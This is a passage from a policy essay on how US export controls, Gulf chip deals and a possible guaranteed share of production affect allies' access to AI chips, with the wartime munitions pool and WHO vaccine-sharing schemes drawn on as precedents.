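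Some safeguards don't require allies. Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, considers a project run by the US government alone, without taking a position on whether the government should run one. She recommends that Congress create a board of technical experts with the legal power to approve or refuse the training of each new model. Under MacAskill's plan, an American majority would make that decision, so in this respect her national project would have a stricter check on training. A joint project could adopt such a board and let the allies appoint some of its members, which would give them a say over training without requiring governments to vote on each model.

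MacAskill has become less sure that any of this is desirable. He now gives more weight to the possibility that AI will improve itself less explosively than he feared, and that ordinary commercial pressure will make companies solve alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to do what their makers intend. Both would weaken the case for a monopoly. Forethought does not currently plan to continue the work.

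A monopoly would also be difficult to achieve. Bostrom points out that a jointly owned project doesn't by itself prevent rivals, and that even Intelsat, whose founders had committed to a single global system, ended up competing with its own members. China has far more reason to build frontier AI than the Soviet Union had to build an international telephone network. MacAskill would therefore cut off all AI-related trade with countries that train AI without permission, and let members buy frontier chips as a benefit of joining. Belfield would have manufacturers sell their newest chips to the partnership first, and perhaps eventually only to the partnership for a time, so that private labs would have to join to keep up. In both plans, the joint lab stays ahead only if its members control who can buy AI chips.

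## The rules that now decide which countries get AI chips

The United States government decides which countries can buy most of the world's advanced AI chips, including those TSMC makes in Taiwan. It does this through export controls, which the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security writes and enforces. The Bureau's foreign direct product rule extends these controls to chips made abroad with certain American technology, software or equipment, which every leading chipmaker uses.

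The controls took their present form on 19 November 2026, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) came into force. It is an interim final rule, so it binds companies while the agency collects comments and decides whether to revise it.

### How a foreign buyer gets chips today

For example, a British company that wants 10,000 of Nvidia's best chips for a data centre near London orders them from Nvidia or from a firm that builds the chips into servers. The seller then works out whether the sale needs a licence, which depends on the chip, the destination, the buyer's owners and the data centre's customers. If the sale needs one, the seller applies to the Bureau.

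The controls apply to chips above set performance levels, measured mainly by total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100 does nearly 2,000 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is nearly 16,000. Any chip a lab would choose for training a frontier model is well above the threshold.

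Sellers need a licence to send chips to about 45 destinations, whoever the buyer is, according to The Legal 500's *‘AI Diffusion’ 2.0* (2026), a guide for companies. About 40 were on the list before November, mostly countries that are under an American arms embargo or that Washington considers a security risk. The new rule added Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher than normal risk that buyers will pass chips on to China. American companies building in those five countries are exempt if the Bureau receives monthly reports. Britain, Japan, Germany and the Netherlands aren't on the list.

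A seller also needs a licence, wherever the buyer is located, if the buyer or its ultimate parent company is headquartered in China, Macau or another embargoed country. For example, the rule covers sales to a Chinese firm's subsidiary in London.

The check on a data centre's customers is new. Until November, a Chinese company that couldn't buy chips could often rent them from a data centre in a third country. Now the seller needs a licence if it knows the data centre will provide more than 12 million TPP to companies from China, Macau or the embargoed countries. The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026), citing TechCrunch, puts this at about 750 H100s. An operator can't avoid the threshold by splitting the chips among several connected sites. If the operator refuses to give enough information about its customers, the Bureau presumes the seller knew.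 Systems that only recommend products or content are exempt, which helps Chinese shopping and social media companies.

| Buyer | Does the seller need a licence? |
|---|---|
| A British company building in Britain | No |
| A Singaporean company building in Singapore | Yes |
| An American company building in Singapore | No, but the Bureau must receive monthly reports |
| A ministry of the United Arab Emirates | No |
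| G42, an Emirati AI company | No, until April 2027 |
| Most other Emirati companies | Yes, and the Bureau presumes it will approve |
| A Chinese-owned company in any country | Yes |
| A data centre in any country that supplies more than 12 million TPP to Chinese companies | Yes, decided case by case |

The check on customers overrides the more favourable rows. An Emirati ministry or a British company would need American permission to rent a thousand H100s to a Chinese lab, even if the rental began years after the chips arrived. The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026) points out that chips already installed abroad can come under a new licence requirement because their use has changed. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), from the law firm Holland & Knight, adds that the control reaches a customer from an allied country who trains a model for a Chinese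 company. Washington can therefore restrict whom a data centre in Manchester serves, even though it required no licence when the chips were shipped.

The Bureau hasn't published the factors it will weigh when it decides licences case by case, so buyers who need those licences can't tell in advance what would earn approval.

Our British company, with no Chinese owners or customers, doesn't need a licence under any of these rules. It can buy chips, but nobody has to sell it any. Nvidia can fill an American order first, or charge more than the company can pay.

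An ally's freedom to buy chips could also end quickly, because the Commerce Secretary can add any country to the licence list after consulting either the Secretary of State or the President's national security adviser. The November rule came into force three days after the Bureau released it, although the public can comment until 19 January 2027. The rule also contains a warning that countries which tolerate evasion may face import restrictions or a lower status in the export control system. The law firm Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) reports that the Treasury and the National Security Council directed the work and wrote the rule, so allies that have lobbied the Commerce Department may have focused on the wrong part of the government.

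The Bureau can also interpret an old rule more broadly than companies did. It now maintains that an earlier control always covered data centres where a Chinese company remotely used more than half of the compute. Holland & Knight report that it advises companies in violation to turn themselves in. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by another law firm, Morrison Foerster, calls the Bureau's claims about past deployments contestable. An operator who followed the common reading in 2025 may still prefer to seek a licence rather than contest those claims.

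These controls would still apply to an ally that designed its own chips. The Bureau requires a licence when a factory such as TSMC's hands over certain advanced chips, unless the designer is on its approved list or qualifies as "authorised". Designers based in Taiwan or in the countries with the best standing in the American system can qualify. Israeli designers can't, and the law firm Holland & Knight expects immediate disruption for any that the Bureau hasn't already approved. Israel is one of the United States' closest military partners, so close military ties evidently don't guarantee that a country's designers can qualify.

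### The AI Diffusion Rule

The AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration published in January 2025, five days before it left office, came closer than any other American regulation to allocating chips by country. *The AI Diffusion Framework*, an analysis by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, describes how the rule divided the world into three tiers.

Tier 1 consisted of eighteen close allies and chip-making economies, including Britain, Canada, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, the Netherlands, France and Germany. They could import as many chips as they liked. Tier 3, which included China, Russia, Iran and others under arms embargoes, got none. Tier 2 covered everyone else, from India, Israel, Singapore and Switzerland to Yemen. It also included Poland and the Baltic states, despite their NATO membership and strong support for American security policy.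 CSIS suspects that a country's tier also depended, unofficially, on whether it could enforce export controls as strictly as the United States does.

Each Tier 2 country had a fixed allocation of 49,901 H100-equivalents to last through 2027, so a country that used it all in 2025 would have had to wait until 2028 for more. Small orders of up to about 1,700 H100-equivalents didn't count towards the limit and needed only a notice to the Bureau, not a licence. A Tier 2 company that wanted much more could apply for special status, which let it have up to about 100,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025, 270,000 a year later and 320,000 by the end of 2027. To qualify, it had to meet strict security requirements, show that it was cutting Chinese suppliers out of its business, and get approval from four American departments. The Bureau also strongly encouraged the company to have its own government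 give assurances to Washington first.

The basic allocation was substantial. CSIS put its price at about $1.25 billion, and OpenAI had trained GPT-4 on roughly 25,000 older, weaker chips. But the limit was a fixed amount of compute, so it allowed fewer chips as they became more powerful. It would have allowed about 22,000 of Nvidia's B200s or 13,200 of its GB300s, and CSIS expected it to allow only some 6,400 of the chips on sale in 2027. A country's compute would stay the same but make up a shrinking share of the world's total.

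American cloud companies could build in Tier 2 under different limits. A company that met 19 security and policy requirements could get one authorisation covering most of the world. It then had to keep at least 50 per cent of its AI compute in the United States and at least 75 per cent in the United States and Tier 1 combined, and it could put no more than 7 per cent in any single Tier 2 country. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have placed up to 70,000 in Malaysia, for example. It would have needed to build in at least four Tier 2 countries to use the full 25 per cent allowed there.

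These percentages divided compute among countries, but only the United States had a minimum. A company could meet both the 50 and the 75 per cent requirements by keeping all its compute in the United States. The rule allowed Britain and Japan to receive unlimited chips but didn't require that they receive any.

The declared aim was to keep Tier 2 at least one generation behind the most capable models and to reduce the number of spare chips that might reach China. Defenders argued that this would do other countries little harm, because the United States already had over half of the world's AI data centre capacity, and the United States and Tier 1 together had over three quarters. CSIS thought this understated the harm. Malaysia's data centre capacity was projected to grow from 100 megawatts in 2023 to 3,500 in 2027, and the country was about to become the third-largest host after the United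 States and China. CSIS argued that countries resent being forbidden to compete more than being told they are unlikely to win. Tier 2 countries might respond by building a cheaper and less advanced AI industry of their own, and Chinese models with public weights would make that easier.

The defenders' argument about Malaysia had some merit, though. ByteDance, the Chinese owner of TikTok, was expected to lease 628 megawatts there by 2027, nearly a fifth of the projected total. The November 2026 rule targets such leases more directly by taking into account who uses the chips, but it also puts Malaysia on the licence list.

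The limits never applied to anyone. The Bureau of Industry and Security gave exporters 120 days from publication, until 15 May 2025, to comply. On 13 May, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration said it wouldn't enforce the rule. The text stayed in the regulations for another eighteen months, until the November rule formally removed it, along with a licence requirement for exporting the weights of the most advanced models. The US government can still restrict a particular model by direct order, as it did with Fable 5.

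### The March 2026 draft

The administration had promised a simpler replacement, and in late February 2026 the Commerce Department sent a draft to other agencies. According to Bloomberg Government's *US Mulls Requiring Permits for Global Nvidia, AMD AI Chip Sales* (2026), the draft would have required American permission for virtually all exports of AI chips, to any country. The eighteen allies exempted under Biden would have lost their exemption.

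The terms became more demanding with the size of the order. The Indian Express' *US mulls new rules for AI chip exports, including requiring US investments*, which carries a Reuters report, gives these steps:

- For fewer than 1,000 chips, the seller could avoid a licence by monitoring the chips, if the buyer agreed to run software that stopped anyone from linking them into a larger cluster.
- For up to 100,000, the buyer's government would have to give assurances to the American government.
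- For up to 200,000, American export control officials might also visit the site.
- For 200,000 or more, the buyer's country might have to invest in American AI data centres or give security guarantees.

Biden's rule had set a maximum number of chips for most countries. Reuters reported no maximum in this draft, and a country could in principle get as many chips as it was willing to make concessions for. Reuters didn't report how much a country would have had to invest for a given number of chips, and perhaps officials meant to decide that country by country. A rich state would have gained from the change, but Poland would have gained less because it would have exchanged a fixed limit for a negotiation in which it had little to offer.

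Saif Khan, a former Biden official now at the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, thought the rule could reduce diversion to China and make the largest AI supercomputers more secure. But he called the licence requirements too broad, and their worldwide scope suggested to him that the administration wanted bargaining power over allies more than security. He seems right, at least about the largest orders, because investment in an American data centre doesn't stop chips in a foreign one from reaching China.

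The Commerce Department withdrew the draft on 13 March, about two weeks after sending it for review. Freifeld of Reuters reported that an American official said it "was always a draft", while a former official blamed disagreement inside the administration. The November rule didn't bring back worldwide permits or the tiers based on order size. But it gave the Commerce Secretary the power to require licences for exports to more countries, which would let Washington bargain in the same way with any ally it chose.

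### The Gulf agreements

The Commerce Department defended the draft in March, saying it wanted to formalise the approach it had taken with Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates. Both had agreed to invest in the United States in return for chips.

President Trump announced the main arrangements on a visit to the Gulf in May 2025. Press reports at the time said that the Emirates might import up to 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, a fifth of them for the Emirati company G42 and the rest for American companies building there. The Emirates in turn committed to match their AI projects at home with investment in American AI infrastructure. Mondaq's *BIS Eases Export Controls On The UAE* says they have since reaffirmed that commitment.

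Actual permission came more slowly and in smaller amounts. In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised G42 and the Saudi company Humain to buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 GB300s each, subject to security and reporting requirements. That was about a third of the 100,000 a year the press had reported for G42. But by the conversion CSIS used, 35,000 GB300s equal about 133,000 H100s, more than two and a half times what the Diffusion Rule would have allowed the whole country without special status. The authorisation was again an upper limit, and the two companies still had to agree on price and delivery with their suppliers. American companies had a head start. Microsoft said the same month that it had already built up the equivalent of 21,500 A100s, an older Nvidia chip, in the Emirates.

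In July 2026 the Bureau moved the Emirates into the group of countries with the best standing, which otherwise consists of NATO members and other allies. The reasons it gave had little to do with AI. Reuters' *US makes it easier to export certain military items, AI chips* lists Emirati help in the American and Israeli strikes on Iran that began in February, decades of cooperation against Iran's allies, the volume of trade, and over $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States. The Emirates are the only country in the group that doesn't belong to the multilateral regimes through which states coordinate export controls on sensitive goods. Saudi Arabia, which had made a similar deal on chips, stayed outside the group.

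Even so, the Bureau kept the licence requirement for AI chips and exempted only listed buyers. Mondaq's *BIS Upgrades The UAE From Country Group D To Country Group A* lists these as Emirati government agencies, eight American technology companies including Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, and G42 with its subsidiary Core42. G42 and Core42 are listed for only 270 days, until 6 April 2027 according to Mondaq's *Moving Up The Country Ladder*. After that, they must become "U.S. companies" or ask the Bureau to approve them again. Other Emirati firms can apply to join the list, but The National Law Review's *BIS Eases US Export Controls for UAE* calls the process undefined.

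The United Arab Emirates has probably bargained for chips more successfully than any other middle power. It offered military help and enormous sums of money, and its leading AI company could buy chips without a licence for nine months. Few European governments could offer as much money, though most don't currently need a licence to buy chips.

### Who gets served first

When chips are scarce, being near the front of the queue matters more than having permission to buy. American politicians have tried to put American buyers first.

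The GAIN AI Act, a bipartisan Senate bill, would have made chipmakers offer their advanced chips to American customers before selling them to China and other countries of concern. Nvidia opposed the bill, saying the company never deprived American customers to serve the rest of the world. The Senate put the bill into its version of the annual defence act in October 2025, but Congress left it out of the final act that December.

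In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) put a similar priority into regulation. It set out when the bureau would consider letting certain chips go to China, with conditions to protect American customers' orders. A seller's total shipments of a product to China and Macau can't exceed 50 per cent of what it ships for use in the United States. The seller must also show that the sale won't divert factory capacity, anywhere in the world, from making equally advanced or better chips for American users.

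An American rule caps China's supply of a given chip at half the number sold to American users. If Nvidia sold a million in the United States, it could send up to 500,000 to China. The cap gives China no right to the chips. In March, American security requirements were still holding up the shipments, and Reuters thought the requirements might persuade Beijing not to buy at all.

The Bureau sets no such ceiling on what allies buy, which is mostly good for them. But the conditions protect only users in the United States. If a large Chinese order took factory time in Taiwan that would otherwise have gone to chips for Japan or Britain, the seller would not have broken any of the conditions. Taiwan's own companies aren't protected either, although the factories are in their country.

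These conditions show that an allied share would be easier to administer than it may seem. The Bureau already expects a seller to count its shipments by destination, compare them with its American sales and account for the use of foreign factories. It could use the same figures to check that allies had received a minimum share. The obstacle is that Washington has so far promised a minimum only to American buyers and would have to promise one to foreign buyers too.

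### Programmes that promote sales

In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to set up the American AI Exports Program. Groups of American companies propose complete packages of chips, data centre equipment, models, security measures and applications, and name the countries they want to sell them to. The government selects packages and can support them with loans, loan guarantees and diplomacy.

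This could be valuable to a country short of money or expertise, because the chips come with a loan and engineers. But the programme doesn't reserve chips for anyone, and the companies still have to comply with export controls. The package also includes models and cloud services from American firms, so a buyer would be more exposed to an order like the one in June 2026 than if it had bought only the hardware.

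Pax Silica, the supply-chain coalition that the State Department launched in December 2025, is more of a diplomatic arrangement. Its founding declaration commits members to work together on the security of critical minerals, energy, chip manufacturing and AI infrastructure. Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, Israel and Singapore were among the first to sign. The declaration isn't legally binding and specifies no quantities, so the EU and the European governments that joined in June 2026 gained no claim to chips.

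Singapore's experience is the best evidence that membership gives little protection from export controls. It was a founding signatory, and eleven months later a Commerce Department rule put it on the licence list as a diversion risk. The same rule excluded chip designers from Israel, another founder, from "authorised" status. Members may still get a hearing in Washington that other countries don't. The Emirates joined in January 2026 and gained better export control status six months later, but the Bureau's stated reasons were trade, investment and the war with Iran.

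### Whether an ally could demand its chips

None of these arrangements gives any country a legal right to a quantity of American-designed AI chips. The Emirati list comes closest, because it exempts named buyers from the licence requirement until a certain date. But it doesn't oblige anyone to supply them, and the Bureau can amend the list at any time.

If Washington put Britain on the licence list and then refused the licences, British companies would find it hard to challenge the decision in an American court. The Bureau acts under the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which exempts it from the ordinary law on judicial review of government agencies and from having to consult the public before it makes a rule. Claims under the US Constitution remain possible, but a foreign buyer would struggle to find one that applies.

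The buyer's contract would also offer little protection. The buyer could sue a supplier that simply failed to deliver, but commercial contracts usually excuse a supplier when a new government order makes delivery illegal. At best, the buyer would get its deposit back and have to look for other chips.

The British government could complain to the World Trade Organization, whose rules generally prohibit members from restricting exports through quotas or licences. The United States would answer that the restriction falls under the rules' exception for security, and that no panel may overrule its judgement on that. Even if Britain won, the United States could appeal to an appellate body that has had no working quorum since 2019, and the case would stop there. A final ruling would only require the United States to lift the restriction, and wouldn't make Nvidia fill British orders before Microsoft's.

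As with access to models, an ally that wants a dependable supply of chips would need a promise from the US government as well as from the companies. A long-term contract with Nvidia or a deal with TSMC would secure only the companies' promise.

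## How a guaranteed share of chip production would work

Suppose the United States and its chip designers promised an ally a fifth of each year's AI chips. The ally would care more about its share of the world's total compute, because models also run on chips from earlier years. That share could be far from a fifth, depending on ordinary details of the contract.

### From a share of production to a share of the stock

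An ally's stock of chips changes from one year to the next like this:

ally's stock next year = the part of its stock that survives + (its share × the year's production)

In an invented example, the world starts with 100 units of compute, the ally holds 5, and nobody retires any chips. Factories make 100 units in the first year, 200 in the second and 400 in the third. With a share of 20 per cent, the ally buys 20 units, then 40, then 80, so it holds 25 of the world's 200 units after one year, 65 of 400 after two, and 145 of 800 after three. The first row of the table gives these results as percentages, and the other rows change one term of the deal at a time.

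| What the ally receives | After year 1 | After year 2 | After year 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of production, on time | 12.5% | 16.3% | 18.1% |
| The same quantities, each a year late | 2.5% | 6.3% | 8.1% |
| 20% of the chips, at half the speed of everyone else's | 8.1% | 9.6% | 10.3% |
| A fixed 20 units a year | 12.5% | 11.3% | 8.1% |
| Nothing | 2.5% | 1.3% | 0.6% |

Even if everything goes well, the ally's share of the world's chips never quite reaches 20 per cent, because the total still includes the old stock, of which it had only a twentieth. The shortfall halves each time the world's stock doubles, and it shrinks faster when owners retire chips. If every owner scrapped a quarter of its chips each year, the ally would have 19.0 per cent after three years.

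Late delivery can greatly reduce the ally's share, even if the maker never cancels an order. In the second row, the maker serves other customers first and sends the ally each year's quantity twelve months later. The ally ends up with less than half of what it would otherwise have had, because production has doubled in the meantime and other customers have been buying from the larger output. If production kept doubling, the ally would never get above 10 per cent. If production stayed at 100 units a year, the same delay would reduce its share much less, and it would have 11.3 per cent after three years instead of 16.3.

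The third row shows an ally that gets its fifth of the chips by number, but whose chips are half as fast as the rest. It then has only a ninth of the compute. That speed gap is realistic, since one B200 is equivalent to about 2.3 of the H100s it replaced, by the conversion CSIS used for the Diffusion Rule.

A fixed quantity can be a good share at first, but it becomes a smaller one as total supply grows. The Emirates' deal, for up to 500,000 chips a year, is of this type. A fixed number of chips holds its value better than the fixed amount of compute in the fourth row of my table, because each generation of chips is faster, but it still shrinks as a share if the makers sell more chips every year.

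The guarantee also has to stay in force. If the seller stopped deliveries after the third year and production doubled again, the ally's share of the world's compute would fall from 18.1 to 9.1 per cent within a year, even though the ally would still have every chip it had bought.

### What the contract would have to say

#### What to count

A contract could define the share in wafers, finished chips or H100-equivalents. Wafers are the discs of silicon on which TSMC makes dozens of processors at a time. A share of wafers is a share of factory time, so it suits an ally with its own chip designs. Any other ally would still need Nvidia's permission to use its designs, as well as memory and capacity at the plants that mount memory and processors together.

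Finished chips are easier to count. Only a few plants make them, and inspectors could check the total against the number of memory stacks that go into them. But a seller could meet a quota of chips by supplying older models. MacAskill's plan for Forethought has this weakness. It lets members buy frontier chips but gives "H100s or better" as an example of what qualifies, and Nvidia announced the H100 in 2022.

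Counting chips in H100-equivalents accounts for older chips being less powerful, but it requires an agreed conversion rate, and no single rate is fair for every use. Nvidia designed its H20 to fit under American limits on sales to China, and by total processing performance it counts as only about 0.15 of an H100. But it reads from memory faster than an H100 does, and memory speed often limits how fast a model can answer users. An ally that mainly wanted to run models might therefore be happy with H20s, while one that wanted to train models would find them much less useful. The simplest solution is to give the ally a fifth of every type of chip each quarter. This removes the need for a conversion rate and prevents the seller from filling the quota with last year's stock or leaving all the deliveries until December.

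The contract also has to define whether the share is of all chips made or only of those on sale. *The Compute Coalition* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment for International Peace paper, estimates that Google holds roughly a quarter of the world's AI computing power. Google designs many of its own chips and keeps most of them for its own data centres. If a quarter of production never reached the open market, a fifth of the chips on sale would be only 15 per cent of the chips made. Chinese production makes much less difference to the total, as the paper forecasts that it will be 1 to 2 per cent of the American figure in 2026.

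#### Who makes the promise

A guaranteed share would require at least a treaty with the US government and supply contracts with each chip designer, because no single party can guarantee delivery. TSMC can promise factory time, but it makes Nvidia's chips to Nvidia's order and can't give them to anyone else. Nvidia can promise chips, but only while the US government lets it export them. The government owns no chips, but in the treaty it could promise not to block exports. It could also promise allies priority by making designers serve them first as a condition of their licences for other sales, much as it already protects American customers when it considers sales to China. Ideally, Taiwan and South Korea would sign the treaty too, since either could hold up exports from factories on its territory.

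#### Price

Most allies can afford the market price, so the guarantee needs a price clause mainly to stop a seller from defeating it by overcharging. The ally could ask for the lowest price that any large American customer paid for the same chip in the same quarter.

Even at that price, a fifth of the computing equipment going into the world's AI data centres in 2026 would cost about $160 billion, roughly twice what Britain spends on defence in a year. Phillips-Robins and colleagues put worldwide spending on these data centres at almost $1 trillion in 2026, and they cite Bank of America's estimate that computing equipment, mostly chips, makes up about 80 per cent of capital costs. No middle power would buy a fifth by itself, so a share of this size makes sense only for a group of allies, and companies in those countries would have to do most of the buying.

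The allies would also have to choose between a right to buy chips and a duty to buy them. A right is cheaper for the allies, but it requires the seller to reserve chips that they may not buy. A duty gives the seller a reason to expand production. Forethought's plan for an international project notes that governments could commit to buying a very large number of chips at a future date, which would reduce the uncertainty for Nvidia and TSMC. If production expanded as a result, American buyers would lose less than a fifth of the chips they could otherwise have had, and the arrangement would more easily win support in Washington.

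#### Resale and location

An ally that isn't ready to use its chips will want to sell them. If it bought them cheaply, it could resell them to anyone at a profit, and some would probably end up in China. A sensible rule would let it sell unused chips to other members of the group at the price it paid, then return any that are left to the original seller. It should also be able to postpone a purchase, but the contract would need to record the postponed amount as a percentage of the later year's production, because a fixed number of chips would lose value in the same way as a late delivery.

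Location matters at least as much. A German company can rent chips in Texas, but the US government can end the rental, so under a strict contract those chips wouldn't count toward Germany's share. Chips in Finland or Canada would be much safer for Germany, and counting them would let the group put its data centres wherever it could build them fastest.

The more tempting loophole is to count chips in American-owned data centres on allied soil. Washington could deliver a fifth of the world's chips to allied territory without giving the allies control of any of them. Four-fifths of the chips in the Emirates' deal were for American companies building there, so the Emirates' yearly share was 500,000 chips if those are included and 100,000 if they are not. An ally might accept such chips as part of its share, but it should insist on a separate minimum for chips owned by its own companies and agencies.

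### The wartime munitions pool

Britain and the United States tried dividing munitions output between allies in the Second World War. In January 1942, a few weeks after the attack on Pearl Harbor, Churchill and Roosevelt declared their countries' munitions a common pool and set up the Munitions Assignments Board to divide it. The board had one branch in Washington, under Roosevelt's adviser Harry Hopkins, and another in London. Both answered to the Combined Chiefs of Staff, the committee of the two countries' military commanders.

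The board assigned finished weapons to the two countries' own forces or to other allies. It had no fixed percentages and divided the weapons according to strategic need as the war went on. Britain received most of its American weapons under Lend-Lease, so it didn't have to pay for them at the time.

Britain received a large supply of munitions under this arrangement, with American factories providing more than a quarter of the British Empire's total by 1943 and 1944. But "need" was a weak basis for a claim once the Americans needed more themselves. In January 1942 the two air forces agreed how many American aircraft Britain would get. By June, large numbers of American crews were finishing training and their commanders wanted the aircraft for them, so a new agreement cut Britain's allocation.

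The Soviet Union was instead promised set quantities. In a protocol signed in Moscow in October 1941, Britain and the United States agreed to send it supplies that included a combined 500 tanks and 400 aircraft a month. American shipments fell well behind after Pearl Harbor, and Roosevelt ordered his officials to make up the shortfall ahead of most other claims. Everyone could see what the Americans owed and how far behind they were, which was harder to judge for Britain because its claim was based on strategy. A guaranteed share of chips would also let allies see what they were owed and how late it was.

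The pool also depended on a common enemy. The United States ended Lend-Lease within weeks of Japan's surrender in 1945. The British government had expected more notice and was dismayed.

### Shares of vaccine production

Vaccine makers have signed contracts that look much more like a guaranteed share of chips for allies. The contracts grew out of a dispute involving Indonesia, whose position was a little like that of the Netherlands or South Korea in AI. Indonesia had been sending samples of H5N1 bird flu to the World Health Organization (WHO), and companies elsewhere used such samples to develop vaccines that Indonesia then struggled to buy. It stopped sending samples and argued that they were its property.

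The WHO's members responded in 2011 with the Pandemic Influenza Preparedness Framework. A company that wants virus samples from the WHO's network signs a contract and offers something in return. Vaccine makers choose at least two of six options. They can donate at least 10 per cent of their production in a pandemic, for example, or reserve at least 10 per cent for the WHO at an affordable price. A footnote allows these shares to range from 5 to 20 per cent.

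WHO's *Influenza* page describes advance supply agreements that give WHO set percentages of vaccine doses "in real time", meaning as they come off the production line. WHO insisted on this because, in the 2009 swine flu pandemic, donated vaccine often reached poor countries only after rich ones had filled their own orders. Chip buyers face the same problem when deliveries are late.

The companies negotiated the percentages down. In the first nine contracts with vaccine makers, only Novartis agreed to donate the full 10 per cent. GlaxoSmithKline agreed to donate 7.5 per cent and reserve 2.5. Most of the smaller firms donated 8 and reserved 2, so the WHO got about 10 per cent from each rather than 20. Another nine active manufacturers were then using the WHO's flu network without a contract.

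By 2026 the WHO had more than 100 agreements, including some with makers of drugs and tests. According to WHO's *15 years of PIP implementation*, they secure about 11 per cent of future pandemic vaccine production. That is an achievement, because the companies are independent and the WHO's main lever is its supply of virus samples. But there has been no flu pandemic since 2009, so nobody knows whether the companies would deliver.

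For chips, as for vaccines, a guaranteed share of current production is better than a stockpile because both go out of date in storage, chips more slowly. Manufacturers had pledged 110 million of the 150 million doses for a planned stockpile of bird flu vaccine, but the US National Academies report that those pledges came to nothing, because the 2009 pandemic showed that a stored vaccine would probably be a poor match for whichever strain arrived.

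A factory's home government can also block exports that the company has promised. The United States could do this with chips, as India did with Covid-19 vaccines. The Serum Institute of India had agreed to supply hundreds of millions of doses to Covax, the international vaccine-sharing scheme, but in March 2021 the Indian government held back exports as infections rose sharply at home. Deliveries to Covax did not resume until November.

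The WHO's members went further with the Pandemic Agreement, which they adopted in May 2025. Article 12, as given in "The World and Japan" Database (2025), covers vaccines, treatments and tests for any disease that causes a pandemic emergency. Each participating manufacturer would sign a binding contract with the WHO for rapid access "targeting 20%" of its real-time production. The only firm minimum is a donation of 10 per cent of production. The manufacturer would reserve the rest of the 20 per cent for the WHO at affordable prices, with some flexibility depending on the manufacturer's nature and capacity. The WHO would distribute the products according to risk and need.

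None of this is in force. The agreement leaves the details to an annex, and countries can't begin to ratify the agreement until they have agreed on the annex. They missed their deadline of May 2026. In November they were still negotiating and hoped to finish by May 2027, according to WHO's *Member States reiterate commitment to finalize Pandemic Agreement PABS Annex* (2026).

The pandemic treaty talks are held up by issues other than the 20 per cent share. Health Policy Watch's *Despite Delays, Negotiations Over Critical PABS Annex to WHO Pandemic Treaty* lists disputes over whether manufacturers should also share products in lesser emergencies, whether their payments should depend on sales, and how freely researchers may use the genetic data. Negotiators on chips should probably expect similar disputes. They might agree on a percentage within days and then spend years deciding what counts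 towards it.

Separate deals with the United States are making the talks harder. By late April 2026, nearly three dozen countries had signed agreements to give the US government pathogen samples and data in exchange for health aid. Suerie Moon of the Geneva Graduate Institute, writing in Health Policy Watch, compares such deals to termites in the wood of a house still under construction. Chip negotiations have the same weakness. Each ally that makes its own arrangement with Washington, as the Emirates did, has less reason to hold out for a common share, and its partners lose some bargaining power.

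### Power, permits and money

An ally with a guaranteed share of chips would still need a data centre to run them in. Phillips-Robins and colleagues modelled the finances of a 100-megawatt AI data centre in ten countries and concluded that how soon it opens affects its value more than electricity prices, taxes or tariffs do. In the United States, opening a year late would cost the owner about $550 million, or 5.5 per cent of the data centre's lifetime value, while doubling the price of electricity would cost $441 million.

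They also estimated that a large operator needs about 22 months to get from approval to the first running chips in the Emirates, 24 in the United States, 34 in Britain, 40 in South Korea and 42 in Germany. These figures are rough, because they rest partly on the researchers' judgement from a small number of finished and announced projects, and they leave out early planning. The Emirati figure also predates the war with Iran, which has damaged data centres in the Emirates. But the 18-month gap between the United States and Germany is probably too big to be explained by the method alone.

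Most of the delay comes from the electricity grid. German grids are among the most congested in Europe, and some British projects have waited ten years or more for a connection. Many American developers avoid the wait by burning gas on site. A treaty on chips wouldn't secure the turbines the allies would need to do the same, and GE Vernova, one of the largest turbine makers, says it has sold out through 2028.

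If the invented ally receives its chips on time but needs another year to power each delivery, it will have 9.0 per cent of the world's running compute after three years, about half of what it has paid for. Today's buyers usually avoid this by having chips delivered at the end of construction. A guaranteed share with fixed delivery dates would prevent them from doing so, and Phillips-Robins and colleagues warn that chips could end up in warehouses if such dates become normal.

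The amount of power needed is as daunting as the wait. Epoch AI, a research group, expects AI data centres to draw more than 100 gigawatts worldwide by 2030. A fifth of that is 20 gigawatts, the output of about twenty typical nuclear power stations and more than half of Britain's average electricity use. Europe has barely started building this capacity. In June 2025 the European Commission received 76 non-binding expressions of interest for its AI Gigafactories, a plan for up to five centres with about 100,000 chips each. All five together would hold as many chips as the Emirates' deal allows in one year. By June 2026 nobody had started building one. OpenAI's data centre in Abilene, Texas, received its first chips in June 2025 and was running an estimated 100,000 by that December.

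The Carnegie paper proposes a "compute coalition" of democracies, a loose network with no formal organisation. Members would speed up permits and grid connections at home and fast-track security checks for one another's investors. They would also invest jointly in weak parts of the supply chain, such as critical minerals. The paper argues that the United States needs such a coalition too, because its grid is under strain and many Americans don't want data centres near them. Canada has hydroelectric power, Australia has sun, and northern Europe has wind and a cool climate.

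Phillips-Robins and colleagues want chip export rules that favour coalition members. They suggest tiers like the Diffusion Rule's, but more durable and perhaps negotiated with allies. They don't propose a fixed share, and their reasoning gives some grounds to doubt that one is needed. A Wall Street analyst told them that anyone with the power to run a GPU will find demand for it, whatever the power costs. If that stays true, countries with spare power will get chips without a guarantee, which would be no use to countries that lack power.

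A guaranteed share of chip production is probably worth little to an ally while electricity is scarcer than chips. It would become valuable if chips became scarcer than electricity, or if the US government told Nvidia to serve American customers first. An ally can't know in advance which shortage will come, and a power station takes longer to build than a chip takes to make, so the ally would do well to start building power stations before it has a guarantee.

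### Keeping the chips or trading them for access

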